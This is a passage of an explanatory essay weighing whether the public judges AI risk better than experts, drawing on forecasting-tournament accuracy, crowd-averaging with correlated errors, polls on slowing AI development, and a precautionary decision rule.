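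The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. The results for the most accurate quarter of participants therefore don't support either the worried or the unworried.

Specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, but they differed sharply on AI. The table shows the average chance each group gave to what actually happened.

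| Result by mid-2025 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Treating each row as a yes/no forecast gives average Brier scores of about 0.58 for specialists and 0.82 for superforecasters, both much worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. The specialists did better, which is some evidence that knowing about AI helps in predicting it. But specialists may just expect more progress in whatever field they study. On climate technology, where progress was slower than expected, specialists were further off than superforecasters. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram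 in 2024, superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50.

The tournament's results are worse for the public. A comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the distance from the middle of the field to the bottom 3%. The questions covered more than AI, and the comparison group hadn't spent months debating them. Still, if the public judges the risk of an AI catastrophe better than specialists do, it would have to be better than specialists at the hardest kind of forecast while being clearly worse at easier ones.

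### When a crowd beats its members

The public's combined judgment about AI may be good even if individual opinions are poorly informed, because a large group can be wiser than most of its members. In the tournament, the median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. On the benchmark that produced the Brier scores for superforecasters and GPT-4.5, the median public forecast at one time ranked second only to the superforecasters.

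They do so only if people make different mistakes. When one person guesses too high and another too low, their errors cancel. When everyone has seen the same film, they don't. If individual errors have a standard deviation of σ, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ, the error of the average of n people has a standard deviation of

σ × √[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Suppose individual estimates of a risk are typically off by 20 percentage points. If 1,000 people make independent errors (ρ = 0), their average is typically off by only 0.6 points. If their errors have a modest correlation of 0.25, the average is typically off by 10 points, about the same as the average of four independent people, and adding another million people barely helps. These figures also assume that errors centre on zero. Averaging does not remove a bias that everyone shares, however large the crowd.

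People's errors about AI are probably far from independent. Quinnipiac found that more than six times as many Americans thought AI was moving faster than they had expected as thought it was moving slower. If their errors had been random, the two groups would have been about the same size. Experts share errors too, because they read the same papers and work in the same few places. Nobody has measured whether the public's errors or the experts' errors are more alike.

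Polls on the pace of AI development also count votes instead of averaging estimates, which makes shared errors more dangerous. If each of 1,001 people independently has a 55% chance of being right, the majority is right more than 99.9% of the time, but if each has a 45% chance, the majority is wrong just as often. A large majority for slowing therefore shows that most people agree, but not whether they are right.

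### The argument from caution

A defender of the public could accept all of this and reply that people can reach a sound conclusion without accurate forecasts by following a rule of thumb, such as not rushing an unfamiliar technology that might do irreversible harm. This rule favors a slowdown because companies could speed up again if it proved unnecessary, whereas extinction would be permanent.

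Many people seem to want a slower pace without predicting disaster. In the May 2026 poll behind YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026), 71% said AI development was moving too fast, but only 51% were pessimistic about its long-term impact.

Experts' forecasts partly support the rule. In the written explanations that the Forecasting Research Institute collected, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. If slowing AI cut the chance of catastrophe by 2100 from 10% to 2%, Δp in the decision rule would be 8 percentage points. Slowing would then be worthwhile for anyone who thought the catastrophe was more than 12.5 times as bad as the delay.

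Eight points is almost certainly too high, though. In the panel's slow scenario, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, perhaps because the technology has run into limits. A government that delays AI by two years doesn't create those limits, and may just face the same dangers two years later. The forecasts show that experts think a world with slow progress is safer, but not how much a policy could reduce the risk.

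One objection to the argument from caution is that a view can be right by luck. Someone who always says "slow down" will be right whenever a technology turns out to be dangerous, even if they can't tell which technologies are dangerous. If Amodei is right that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 but could greatly reduce the risk now, a public that was tracking the danger should have become much more supportive of slowing since then, but its support has stayed level or fallen slightly.

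This reply is good but not decisive. Laws and treaties take years, so people who wanted AI development slowed in 2026 had reason to ask for it in 2023. The public also doesn't object to everything new. British adults opposed a ban on new AI research in 2024, but a majority backed a ban on smarter-than-human AI a few months later.

A rule can also be worth following even if it is usually wrong. If one smoke alarm in 20 means a real fire and the rest are mostly burnt toast, leaving the house is sensible for anyone who thinks being caught in a fire is more than 20 times as bad as standing in the street. The person who leaves needn't believe that the house is probably on fire, or be better than the neighbours at guessing whether it is. If the public's caution works this way, the public differs from the experts in how heavily it weighs irreversible harm, which is a difference in values rather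 than better calibration.

### The verdict on better calibration

Where forecasts can be checked, the evidence is against the public being better calibrated than experts. The public expected slower progress than experts did and was less accurate. Researchers' own errors are a good reason to distrust their reassurance, but they are evidence for the public's judgment only if the public avoided the same errors.

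There is no way to test whether the public or experts are better calibrated about the chance of catastrophe. The public could be closer to the truth about extinction despite being less accurate about mathematics scores and software, but there is no evidence that it is. Different values and distrust can already partly explain the gap between public and expert attitudes, so it would be strange to attribute it to the public's better judgment.

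A partial test may come within a decade. Experts who thought a major AI harm event would happen by 2050 gave even odds that it would come by 2035, which implies roughly a 31% chance by then (0.62 × 0.5). If one happens by 2050, the Brier scores, where lower is better, will be 0.14 for the experts' 62% forecast and 0.42 for the public's 35%. If none does, the scores will be 0.38 and 0.12, and the public will have been right to worry less about such an event than the experts.
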